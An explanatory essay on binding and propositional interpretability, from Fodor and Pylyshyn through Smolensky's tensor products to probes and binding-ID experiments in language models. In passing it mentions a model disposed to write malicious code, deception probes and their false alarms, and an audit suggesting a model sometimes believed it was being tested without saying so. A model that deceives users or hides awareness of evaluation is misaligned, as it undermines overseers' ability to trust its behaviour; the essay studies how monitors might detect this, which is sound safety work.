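# Can neural networks represent bound propositions that probes can faithfully read out?

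## What is a bound proposition, and why try to read one from a network?

The sentence "the model plans to deceive the user" contains four concepts: model, user, planning and deceiving. Swapping the two nouns gives "the user plans to deceive the model", which has the same four concepts and differs only in who deceives whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate a problem for safety monitoring. Someone who finds those four concepts active inside a language model has learned very little, because both sentences yield the same list and only the first describes a model that its developers should worry about.

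A sentence expresses a proposition, which is a content that can be true or false. A proposition about an action has roles, and whatever occupies a role is its filler. In "the cat chased the dog", an example from *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles* (2021), the cat fills the role linguists call the agent (the doer) and the dog fills the patient role (the one acted on). Binding is the assignment of fillers to roles. The word also covers the pairing of attributes with the things that have them. A reader of "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." has to bind Laos to Alice and Peru to Bob, which gives two propositions, LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). A representation that contains the concepts but not how they are bound is a bag of concepts.

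A bag of concepts holds too little information for some simple tasks. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, consider a small network that reverses sequences of numbers, turning 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2. If its internal state recorded only which numbers were present, the state would be the same for 2, 7, 1, and the network could not reverse both correctly. Treating "2 in first place" and "2 in second place" as separate concepts would fix this, but nothing would then connect the two. Zhang and McCoy also think natural language would need a hopelessly large number of such concepts, one for every word in every grammatical slot.

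Modern language models behave as if they represent more than a bag of concepts, since they can answer questions about who did what. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a system does in terms people can understand. Its problems include whether the models' internal activity contains bindings and whether a researcher can read them reliably.

### Activations, probes and interventions

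Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer it contains little more than the identity of the token. Each layer then adds something, and after the last layer a fixed matrix converts the result into a score for every token that might come next. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) studies Tulu-2-13b, an open model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each activation. A sentence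 of six tokens therefore produces 240 activations, and the binding could be in any of them, or in several at once.

Much of the processing in a layer happens at each position separately, and only attention moves information from one position to another. Roughly, the network compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each earlier position a score, and copies information mainly from the positions with high scores.

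Binding depends on attention combining information from different words. A typical language model processes text from left to right, so in "the doctor treated the nurse", the activation at "doctor" cannot contain the doctor's role, because the verb has not arrived and the sentence could still continue "was treated by the nurse". Only a later position can contain the information that the doctor did the treating, and only after attention has brought "doctor" and "treated" together there. Researchers therefore have to choose which position to probe. Zhang and McCoy read the activation at the full stop, because earlier work had found a summary of the sentence there, while Dawlah and colleagues try both the person's token and the last token of the sentence.

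A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In a network whose activations have only two numbers, "doctor" might contribute (1, 0) and "nurse" (0, 1). If the network just adds them, "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" both produce (1, 1). No probe, linear or not, can recover the roles from such a bag of concepts, because both sentences have the same activation.

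Suppose instead that the network counts the agent twice. The doctor treating the nurse gives (2, 1), and the nurse treating the doctor gives (1, 2). A diagonal line through the origin separates these points, so a linear probe can distinguish them. It subtracts the second number from the first and outputs "doctor" if the result is positive and "nurse" if it is negative. Real activations are messier, but if another sentence about the doctor treating the nurse lands at (2.1, 0.8), its score is 1.3, still on the doctor's side of the line. To find the weights, researchers collect many activations with known labels and fit the weights that separate them best. Zhang and McCoy write the general form as Wh + b, where h is the activation, W contains the fitted weights and b is a fitted offset, with one score for each possible answer.

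A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers use an intervention, which means changing an activation while the model is running. In the toy network, one could let the model process "the doctor treated the nurse", replace (2, 1) with (1, 2), and then ask who treated someone. If the answer switches from the doctor to the nurse, the model was probably using those numbers to keep track of the roles. If the answer stays the same, the model gets it from somewhere else, and the probe had found a by-product. A careful experimenter also tries changes of the same size in other directions, as Dawlah and colleagues do, because a large enough change in almost any direction can disturb a model's output.

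### Chalmers's case for reading propositions

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the fullest argument for looking for propositions in AI systems. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he holds that researchers should interpret these systems in terms of propositional attitudes. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it, intending it, supposing it for the sake of argument, or giving it a probability of one in four. People often explain one another this way. Someone who believes that it is hot outside and someone who wants it to be hot outside have the same proposition in mind but will act differently.

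Chalmers separates this from conceptual interpretability, which aims to find out what concepts a system is using and has had some striking successes. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers discusses, Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few units from a very large set. The largest version had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

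Such a method produces a list, and Chalmers objects that a list is not enough. If a researcher finds *kill* and *humans* on it, the system might equally represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". More recent tools have the same limitation. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce later. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick", which is useful to an auditor but doesn't show who is tricking whom. Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the lens captures such roles, and their tests belong with the other evidence on who did what to whom.

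Some monitors produce a single score instead of a list. A deception probe, for example, scores how deceptive a response looks, but the score does not identify who is deceiving whom or about what. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that such probes pick up spurious correlations and flag responses that are not deceptive. They attribute this to the variety of deception, not to missing bindings, so their result does not directly support Chalmers.

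Besides finding the right proposition, a probe would need to identify the system's attitude toward it. In Chalmers's example, a lending system might believe that members of some group often fail to get loans, or it might have that as a goal. The deception sentence raises the same problem. A model summarizing a news story about a scheming chatbot should represent the proposition that a model plans to deceive a user, because that is part of understanding the story. A monitor that raised an alarm every time it found this proposition, even correctly bound, would raise a false alarm whenever someone pasted in the story.

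Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal. A thought-logging system would take the computational facts about an AI as input and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. A simple log for a chess program would list the goal of winning the game, the judgement (with probability 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to the most significant attitudes, or to occurrent ones, meaning those active at a given moment. A neural network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations. Its dispositional attitudes, which are comparable to a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in its weights. Bindings that a model forms while reading a passage are occurrent.

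The philosopher David Lewis posed an older version of this problem in 1974, when he asked how one could get from all the physical facts about a man named Karl to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. This was a thought experiment, because nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, and can rerun it under any conditions they like. Chalmers calls this a head start but still expects the research programme to take decades.

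One objection is that AI systems have no minds and so have no beliefs to log. Chalmers replies that one can work with generalized attitudes that do not require a mind. Even a thermostat, in some sense, represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. This reply lets the research programme go ahead, but if a thermostat qualifies, then finding a generalized attitude in a language model is a modest discovery, and further criteria are needed to show that the model has anything most people would call belief. Another objection is that a full algorithmic account would predict everything the system does without mentioning goals or beliefs. Chalmers grants that such an account may predict better, but answers that people could hardly follow it and that it would leave out why the system acted as it did.

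Chalmers also connects interpretability methods to theories of what gives an internal state its content. On some theories, which are based on information, a state represents cats if it reliably correlates with cats, while on others, which are based on use, it represents cats if it drives behaviour directed at cats. Probes mostly provide evidence of information, and interventions provide evidence of use. Kenneth Li and colleagues obtained both kinds of evidence in a well-known experiment with a network they trained on the board game Othello. They found that probes could recover which squares had black or white tiles. When they altered the network's activity to encode a white tile in place of a black one, its moves changed to suit the altered board. Chalmers takes this as stronger evidence that the network represents the board than the probe alone could provide.

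Since Chalmers wrote, researchers have built something closer to a thought log. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary prose and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The descriptions are whole sentences, with subjects and objects. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they suggested that the model sometimes took itself to be in a test without saying so. The descriptions also contain falsehoods. When a text refers to a historical dynasty, for example, the description may name a king the text never mentions.

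### Two senses of "faithful"

A description with an invented king is unfaithful to the text, because the king does not appear in the input. It could still be faithful to the model, if the model represented that king while processing the passage.

Both uses of "faithful" are well established. In research on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. In research on explanation, an account is faithful if it reflects the process that led to the model's answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, complain that many researchers confuse the two. The first kind of faithfulness is much easier to measure, because one can check a claim against the input. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), which draws the same distinction for models that reason about images,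 gives this as a reason for focusing on faithfulness to the input. Researchers have no comparable way to check an explanation against the model's own process. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary from one task or model to another.

Feng and colleagues run into this problem with their propositional probes, which detect concepts such as "Alice" and "Laos" at separate tokens and then join them into propositions. They set out to decode the model's beliefs about a passage, but they use "faithful" to mean faithful to the passage, and they score the probes against the propositions they used to write it. This scoring assumes that the model understands the passage well enough to answer questions about it reliably, in which case the passage's propositions and the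 model's should coincide. But people want a monitor for cases where something has gone wrong, and in some of those the assumption may be false.

In one of their own experiments, the model is given a text in which a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female, so the CEO is female. If a stereotype leads the model to bind the CEO to "male" anyway, a faithful probe will output "the CEO is male". Scoring probes against the text would mark that output wrong and mark "the CEO is female" correct, even though the second output misreports what the model represents.

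Feng and colleagues found that their probe showed gender bias, though significantly less than the model's answers did. They conclude that the bias affects how the model binds people to genders as well as how it responds to questions. If they are right, some of the probe's apparent errors were accurate readings of a biased binding. Others may have been ordinary mistakes by the probe, and scoring its output against the text cannot distinguish the two.

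The two senses can also diverge during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that as natural language autoencoders train under the standard recipe, their descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do, but also add more details that the context does not support. Predicting behaviour is only a proxy for faithfulness to the model, but the result means that a readout can make more errors about the text without becoming less informative about the model.

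When a probe outputs "the model plans to deceive the user", it raises three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the network encodes this binding or only the same concepts without their roles. A probe can help answer this if its success depends on the roles. The second is whether the model uses the binding when it answers and acts, which takes interventions to test. The third is whether the model believes the proposition, or is only supposing it or representing what somebody else wrote. Neither probe accuracy nor a successful intervention settles this without some account of what a state must do to count as a belief.

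## Can a network of numbers hold structured propositions at all?

Philosophers and psychologists argued about this question decades before there were language models to probe. In the 1980s, many cognitive scientists took up connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another, and that it learns by changing the strengths of the connections between them. The older view was that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a conventional computer program. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* defended the older view and argued that connectionist networks could not explain how people think structured thoughts.

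Both camps agreed that minds have states that represent the world. They disagreed about whether those states have parts.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity, and they illustrate it with someone who learns English by memorizing a phrase book. Such a person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can always say the other.

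Fodor and Pylyshyn thought nobody could plausibly deny systematicity, since it can be shown with short sentences alone. They could have started from a stronger claim, that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, but this means ignoring the limits of human memory, which connectionists refused to do. David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed to "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but hardly anyone can follow.

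Fodor and Pylyshyn's second premise is that systematicity requires thoughts to have parts. If "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" consist of the same pieces in a different arrangement, then anyone who has the pieces and the rule for combining them can think both thoughts. They turn this into two requirements. First, a complex representation must have constituents, meaning simpler representations that are literally parts of it, and its meaning must depend on what they mean and how they fit together. Second, the processes that operate on a representation must respond to its form. Their example is a machine that writes down P whenever it is given an expression of the form "P and Q", whether P is a single letter or a long formula.

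This premise about what is inside people is inferred from what they can do, and other explanations can fit the same behaviour. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy language devised by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. A speaker who knows the twenty words and a rule for joining them would use the language in the same way as one who has learned the 100 sentences separately. To tell these speakers apart, Evans suggested introducing a new name in one sentence and checking whether the speaker understands it with the other predicates.

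The last premise is that connectionist networks have no constituents. If a unit labelled "A and B" excites a unit labelled "A", the second unit is not part of the first, even though the process resembles the symbol machine's inference. The labels exist only in the researcher's diagram, and swapping them would not change how the network runs.

Building the role into each feature distinguishes "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that it fails as soon as there are two propositions. With roles built in, "John loves Mary" becomes the set John-agent, loves, Mary-patient. Zhang and McCoy considered the same approach for reversing sequences, treating "2 in first place" as a concept of its own. But if John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the set contains two agents, two patients, and the features loves and hates, and it would be the same set if John hated Mary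 and Bill loved Sally. One could add more specific features, such as "agent of hating Sally", but then the network would need roughly as many basic features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't claim that a network could never have structured representations. Engineers can use network units to build a finite-memory version of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and run any symbol system on it. In that case, they said, the symbol system explains the systematicity and the network is only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind. If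 it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, Fodor's term for an inner symbol system with its own grammar, it is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

This dilemma is serious for someone who wants connectionism to replace the symbolic theory of mind, but much less so for someone who wants to read propositions out of a network. A network that "merely" implemented a symbol system would be good for interpretability, because the propositions would be there to find. The more worrying possibility is that networks of numbers can't hold bindings at all, or can do so only by simulating a conventional computer, which nobody designed language models to do.

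*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) identifies a flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks cannot have structured representations. The argument applies to all networks, including those that implement symbol systems, which everyone agrees do have structured representations. If it worked, it would therefore prove something false. The argument could instead be read as assuming that only classical constituents can produce structured meaning. That would exempt the networks that implement symbol systems, but it would also assume most of what the argument was supposed to show.

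Chalmers traces the error to the difference between localist and distributed networks. In a localist network, each concept has its own unit, so concepts can be combined only by switching on their units together, which gives an unordered collection. In a distributed network, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the difference did not matter, because a pattern spread over many units can still lack meaningful parts. That is true, but their argument works only if such a pattern *must* lack them. In a distributed network, the pattern for John can change with John's role in the sentence.

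### Binding by multiplication

The best-known method for representing structured propositions in a network of numbers comes from Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The method binds a filler to a role by multiplying their vectors.

In a small example, the fillers are dog = (1, 0) and cat = (0, 1), and the roles are agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). Dog and agent can have the same numbers because fillers and roles have separate sets of units. Adding the fillers gives (1, 1) for both "dog chases cat" and "cat chases dog", as it did for the doctor and the nurse. Adding the role vectors as well doesn't help, because both sentences have an agent and a patient, so both totals are (2, 2).

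A tensor product multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. The results form a grid with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. For the dog as agent, the top row is 1×1 and 1×0, and the bottom row is 0×1 and 0×0, so the grid has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. The cat as patient puts a 1 in the bottom right corner. The representation of a sentence is the sum of its bindings, so "dog chases cat" has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). In "cat chases dog", the 1s are in the other two corners, so the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0).

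To find who did the chasing, we multiply the grid by the agent vector, (1, 0). For each row, we multiply its numbers by the matching numbers in the vector and add the products. For "dog chases cat", the top row gives 1×1 + 0×0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0×1 + 1×0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for dog.

| | dog chases cat | cat chases dog |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the fillers | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
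| Sum of the tensor products | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| Grid times agent | (1, 0), the dog | (0, 1), the cat |
| Grid times patient | (0, 1), the cat | (1, 0), the dog |

The example leaves out the verb, which could have its own role. A linear probe can read this kind of code because the top left number is 1 when the dog is the agent and 0 otherwise.

The recovery works cleanly because the two role vectors are orthogonal. They are at right angles, so multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives zero. Suppose the patient vector were (0.6, 0.8), which has the same length but points partly in the agent's direction. The grid for "dog chases cat" would then have the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the agent vector would give (1, 0.6), which is the dog plus six tenths of a cat. Smolensky calls this intrusion. For role vectors of equal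 length, its size is the cosine of the angle between them, so the more similar two role vectors are, the more their fillers get mixed up.

The grid still contains the right answer, and the mixing comes from how it was read. The vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 when multiplied by the agent vector and 0 when multiplied by the new patient vector, so multiplying the grid by it gives (1, 0), which is the dog alone. Smolensky proves that a vector like this exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. A researcher who correctly identified the agent vector and used it to read the grid would see a good deal of cat in the agent role even though the network had encoded the sentence perfectly, because reading a role can require a different vector from the one used to write it.

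With only two numbers per role vector, at most two roles can be independent. A third role, such as the instrument in "the dog chased the cat with a stick", would make some intrusion unavoidable. More roles need longer role vectors, and the grid grows quickly because its size is the length of the filler vector times the length of the role vector. Fillers of 100 numbers and roles of 10 need a grid of 1,000. To represent a proposition inside another one, as in "Alice thinks the dog chased the cat", one can bind the whole grid to a further role, which brings the total to 10,000. This nesting can separate "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary", which Fodor and Pylyshyn say even very specific features cannot tell apart.

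A network can also save space by using more roles than it has independent vectors, if some intrusion is acceptable. Smolensky calculates how large the intrusions are when the role vectors point in random directions. If each vector has N numbers, the average intrusion shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and the number of bindings that fit before the intrusions add up to the size of the correct filler grows in proportion to √N. With 101 numbers per role, the formula gives an average intrusion of about 0.08 and room for about 13 bindings. The estimate of 13 is pessimistic because it assumes that the intrusions all add together, when in practice many would cancel. Smolensky calls the gradual loss of accuracy as bindings are added graceful saturation, in contrast to a memory with a fixed number of slots, which works perfectly until it is full and then has to leave something out.

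Tensor products alone do not solve the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Adding the grids for "the dog chases the cat" and "Alice chases Bob" gives the same total as adding those for "the dog chases Bob" and "Alice chases the cat", because both totals contain the same two agents and two patients. Smolensky describes the equivalent problem with pairs of letters, where ab and cd together look just like ad and cb. The solution is to make the roles more specific. A role for the agent of loving, rather than for agents in general, separates the loving from the hating, and a network can build it as the tensor product of a vector for *loves* and a vector for *agent*. Smolensky interprets an earlier model by McClelland and Alan Kawamoto in this way. This avoids Fodor and Pylyshyn's explosion of basic features, because the specific role is made out of reusable parts. Two propositions about chasing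 would still be confused with each other, and each would need its own arbitrary tag, similar to the binding IDs that later researchers found in language models.

### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky's vectors don't have constituents in the sense that matters. Under their definition, which Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought*, one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. For example, the word "John" occurs whenever anyone writes "John loves the girl".

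In the first worked example, the dog's vector occurs as the left-hand column of the grid, but only because each role vector has a single 1 in it. Suppose the agent is instead (0.6, 0.8) and the patient (0.8, −0.6), which are also orthogonal. The grid for "dog chases cat" then has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying it by the agent vector still gives exactly (1, 0), the dog's vector, but neither column is the vector for the dog or the cat. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that something which does not occur cannot cause anything. On their view, a mathematician could calculate the dog's vector from the grid, but no process in the network can be responding to it.

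This conclusion seems hasty. Later units in a network receive weighted sums of earlier activity, and multiplying the grid by the agent vector is a weighted sum. If the next layer has those weights, its output will change when the cat replaces the dog as agent, so the binding affects what the network does. A classicist could answer that the dog's vector has now appeared in the next layer, and that the network is extracting its symbols before using them, as a classical system would. Chalmers accepts that a network would essentially be implementing classical symbol processing if it always had to take its representations apart before using them.

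In 1990 Chalmers tested whether a network could skip that step. He used a recursive auto-associative memory, a type of network invented by Jordan Pollack that learns to compress a small tree of words into a short vector and unpack it again. The sentences had forms like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John", with five possible words for each position, giving 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. The memory turned each sentence into a vector of 13 numbers. Chalmers then trained another network to turn the vector of an active sentence directly into the vector of its passive version, without unpacking it. After training on 75 pairs, the network was tested on the other 50 active sentences, and every output unpacked into the correct passive sentence. The reverse transformation worked equally well.

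A network that had just memorized the 75 pairs would have failed on the rest, so this is good evidence that the transformation responded to structure only implicit in the vectors. But the test was easy, because the compressing network had already trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test, and the 75 training pairs, drawn at random from 125, almost certainly included every word in every position. Chalmers grants that people can form a passive without hearing more than half of all possible sentences, and presents the result only as proof that such a network can exist, for which one working example is enough.

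Also in 1990, van Gelder's *Compositionality* named the two ways a representation can have structure. In concatenative compositionality, the parts literally occur in the whole, as words do in a sentence. Functional compositionality requires only reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. For example, let dog be 1 and cat be 2, and encode a chase as 2 to the power of the agent times 3 to the power of the patient. "Dog chases cat" is then 2 × 9 = 18, and "cat chases dog" is 4 × 3 = 12. No part of 18 stands for either animal, but factorizing it gives the exponents 1 and 2, which identify the dog as the agent and the cat as the patient. Van Gelder argued that connectionist representations could be functionally compositional without being classical.

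Aydede disagrees about the name, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's two requirements for a language of thought, constituents and processes that respond to form, don't specify how the physical system has to realize the constituents. If networks like Smolensky's really meet both requirements, Aydede argues, they have a language of thought, and an exciting new kind of one. Aydede also notes that Fodor and McLaughlin gave little argument that structure has to be explicit before a process can respond to it, beyond asking how else it could work.

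Reading propositions from a network depends mainly on whether a reliable procedure can recover their parts and whether the network's later layers respond to the same structure. What the representation is called matters little. A probe does not need the dog's vector to occupy its own column.

Chalmers quotes another objection from Fodor and McLaughlin, who said that showing a network *can* be systematic was beside the point. They argued that human thought is systematic as a matter of law, so a theory has to explain why it could not be otherwise. One could wire Smolensky's network so that it represents "a loves b" if and only if it represents "b loves a", but one could just as easily wire it to pair "a loves b" with something unrelated. Chalmers replies that a differently wired brain might not be systematic either, and nobody takes this to show that human systematicity is an accident. Connectionists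 do need to explain why ordinary development reliably leads to the right kind of network, and Chalmers admits that they did not have an explanation.

It isn't clear that the classical theory passes this test either. A symbol system could have constituents and processes that respond to form, but a grammar that allows "John" only before the verb and "the girl" only after it. It could then represent "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". To rule this out, a classicist has to add that both expressions belong to the same grammatical category, which constituents alone do not guarantee. Aizawa (2003), in *The Systematicity of Inference*, concludes that both theories depend on arbitrary extra hypotheses, which undermine their power to explain. Matthews (1997), in *Can Connectionists Explain Systematicity*, had already called the classical explanation little more than a promissory note,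 and thought that Smolensky's did little better.

The two sides never agreed. *On being systematically connectionist* reported in the 1990s that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that a network had met the challenge, and Fodor (1997) still argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* that Smolensky's solution did not work. By then they were mostly disputing what counts as an explanation of the human mind, rather than the arithmetic.

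### From possible networks to trained ones

Smolensky chose the roles, the fillers and the rule for combining them, but a network that learns from data has to develop all three itself. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Klaus Greff, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that neural networks generalize poorly because they cannot bind information flexibly while running. They divided the problem into forming separate entities from raw input, keeping the information about each entity separate inside the network, and combining entities to draw new inferences. Tensor products mainly help with the second part. Forming entities is easier from text than from pixels because a sentence is already split into words. Language models have become far better at generalizing since 2020, so the paper's explanation may no longer apply to them, but its three parts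 are still a useful list of what a network has to learn.

In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière calls Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma a false dichotomy and argues that attention gives transformers a "fuzzy" form of variable binding. In an ordinary computer program, a variable such as *agent* has exactly one value at a time. Attention can blend the vectors at several positions, in proportion to their scores. If part of a transformer scored the words in "dog chases cat" as candidates for the agent, and gave the dog 0.9 and the cat 0.1, it would copy a blend of 90% dog and 10% cat. The same operation would work for a doctor and a nurse, so it has some of the generality of a classical rule, but it operates on blends of vectors instead of discrete symbols.

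Millière cites evidence that networks generalize in humanlike ways without built-in symbols, and that computations inside them work on structured representations regardless of content. On Aydede's definition, such a system might still count as having a language of thought. For anyone building a probe, the fuzziness matters more than the label. A probe that must choose one filler would output "the dog chases the cat" whether the dog scored 0.9 or 0.55. At 0.55, the model's representation only slightly favors the dog as the chaser, and the output would hide this.

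Smolensky's construction shows that a network can hold a structured proposition, since four numbers are enough to record who chased whom and a later layer can use them. It doesn't show that training will produce such a code. Training adjusts a language model's weights to make better predictions, and if a shortcut predicts the next word just as well (dogs chase cats more often than cats chase dogs), the model need not develop roles at all. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument doesn't show that it will, because the argument starts from a fact about people, and whether language models are systematic, in their behaviour or in their representations, has to be tested. Even if a model did use tensor products, nobody would know its role vectors in advance. The grid with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) and the grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) both record the dog chasing the cat, under different role vectors.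 Researchers therefore have to work out a model's code by experimenting on the model.

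## How do language models bind an entity to its attribute?

Most current research on binding in language models builds on Feng and Steinhardt's experiments in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They studied two families of open models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. Their main results are for LLaMA 30B, which has about 30 billion weights.

In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer Bangkok. It learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, so that fact is in its weights. The fact that Bob lives in Thailand's capital is only in the prompt, so the model has to keep it in its activations until it answers.

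The model could do this in several ways. By the time it reads "France" it has already read "Alice", so attention could copy Alice's identity into the activation at "France". Or, once the question is asked, the model could find Bob's name in the text and take the nearest country. Feng and Steinhardt hypothesized that the model instead marks Alice and France with one abstract tag, which they call a binding ID, and marks Bob and Thailand with another. To work out where Bob lives, the model would look up Bob's tag and then find the country with the matching tag. The tags work like cloakroom ticket numbers, which match a coat to its owner without describing either.

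Stated formally, if e is the name in pair number k (counting from 0) and a is the country in that pair, then

activation at the name = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activation at the country = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_E(e) is a vector for the name, f_A(a) is a vector for the country, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are the tags. The two tags in a pair don't have to be the same vector, as long as later layers treat them as a match. The formulas also imply that nothing important at "France" is specific to Alice, and vice versa.

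### Moving names and countries around

If the formulas are right, a country's activation should work equally well in a text about somebody else. Suppose a second text says that Carol lives in the capital of Italy. Feng and Steinhardt in effect copied the activations at "Italy", from every layer, over the activations at "France" in the first text. They kept all other activations fixed so that later tokens could not adjust to the change. If the activation at "Italy" contains only Italy and the first tag, the model's output should now place Alice in Rome, but if it also contains Carol's identity, the model should have trouble connecting it with Alice.

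The model gave the answer that the tags predict, and its answer about Bob did not change. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. It also held for names, but they had to copy the activation at the token after the name as well, because both activations contained binding information. When they copied in the activations for both Carol and Italy, the model placed Carol in Italy's capital. When asked about Alice, it spread its probability roughly evenly over the candidates.

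So the link between a person and a country doesn't depend on which person or country it is. It must depend on something the two texts share. One thing they share is that Alice and Carol both come first, so the model might match the first name to the first country by their positions in the text.

LLaMA and Pythia models apply position information during each attention calculation instead of adding it to the residual stream. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt could therefore make attention treat an activation as if it were elsewhere in the text, without changing the activation itself. They moved the two names past each other step by step until the names had swapped positions, then did the same with the two countries. If the models matched names to countries by position, the answers would have reversed. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries slightly favored whichever country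 came later, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it when calculating accuracy.

They call the result position independence, which is a little broader than what they showed. The model does not rely on the tokens' positions when it answers, but it could have used their order earlier, when it computed the tags. For example, the tags could encode "first" and "second". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, find that tags in two newer models follow the order in which entities and relations appear. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) finds that models combine several ways of retrieving an attribute when a text has many entities.

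### Swapping the tags

Moving a whole activation moves its tag and its content together, so it can't show that the two are simply added. For that, Feng and Steinhardt had to isolate the tags. They could not measure b_A(0) or b_A(1) directly, but the formula provides a way to measure the difference. Take the activation at "Thailand" when Thailand comes second, and subtract the activation at "Thailand" when it comes first:

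[f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1)] − [f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)] = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

The country cancels out. In practice they averaged over 500 samples with varying countries, so the countries canceled only on average.

Adding this difference to the activation at "France" should give France the second tag, and subtracting it from the activation at "Thailand" should give Thailand the first. The model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob lives in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names instead should have the same effect. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries should restore the original answers, because each pair matches again.

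The table gives the accuracy for each intervention, measured against the original text. In the last three rows, Feng and Steinhardt used vectors of the same length that pointed in random directions.

| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
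| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, names | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors, both | 0.97 | 1.00 |

An accuracy of 0.00 is much better evidence here than 0.50 would have been. There are only two answers to choose between, so an intervention that merely damaged the model's memory of the text would leave accuracy at about 0.50. Scores near zero mean that the model almost always gave the other person's city. The double swap is also hard to explain as damage, because two damaging changes should do more harm than one, but accuracy returned to 0.97 or more.

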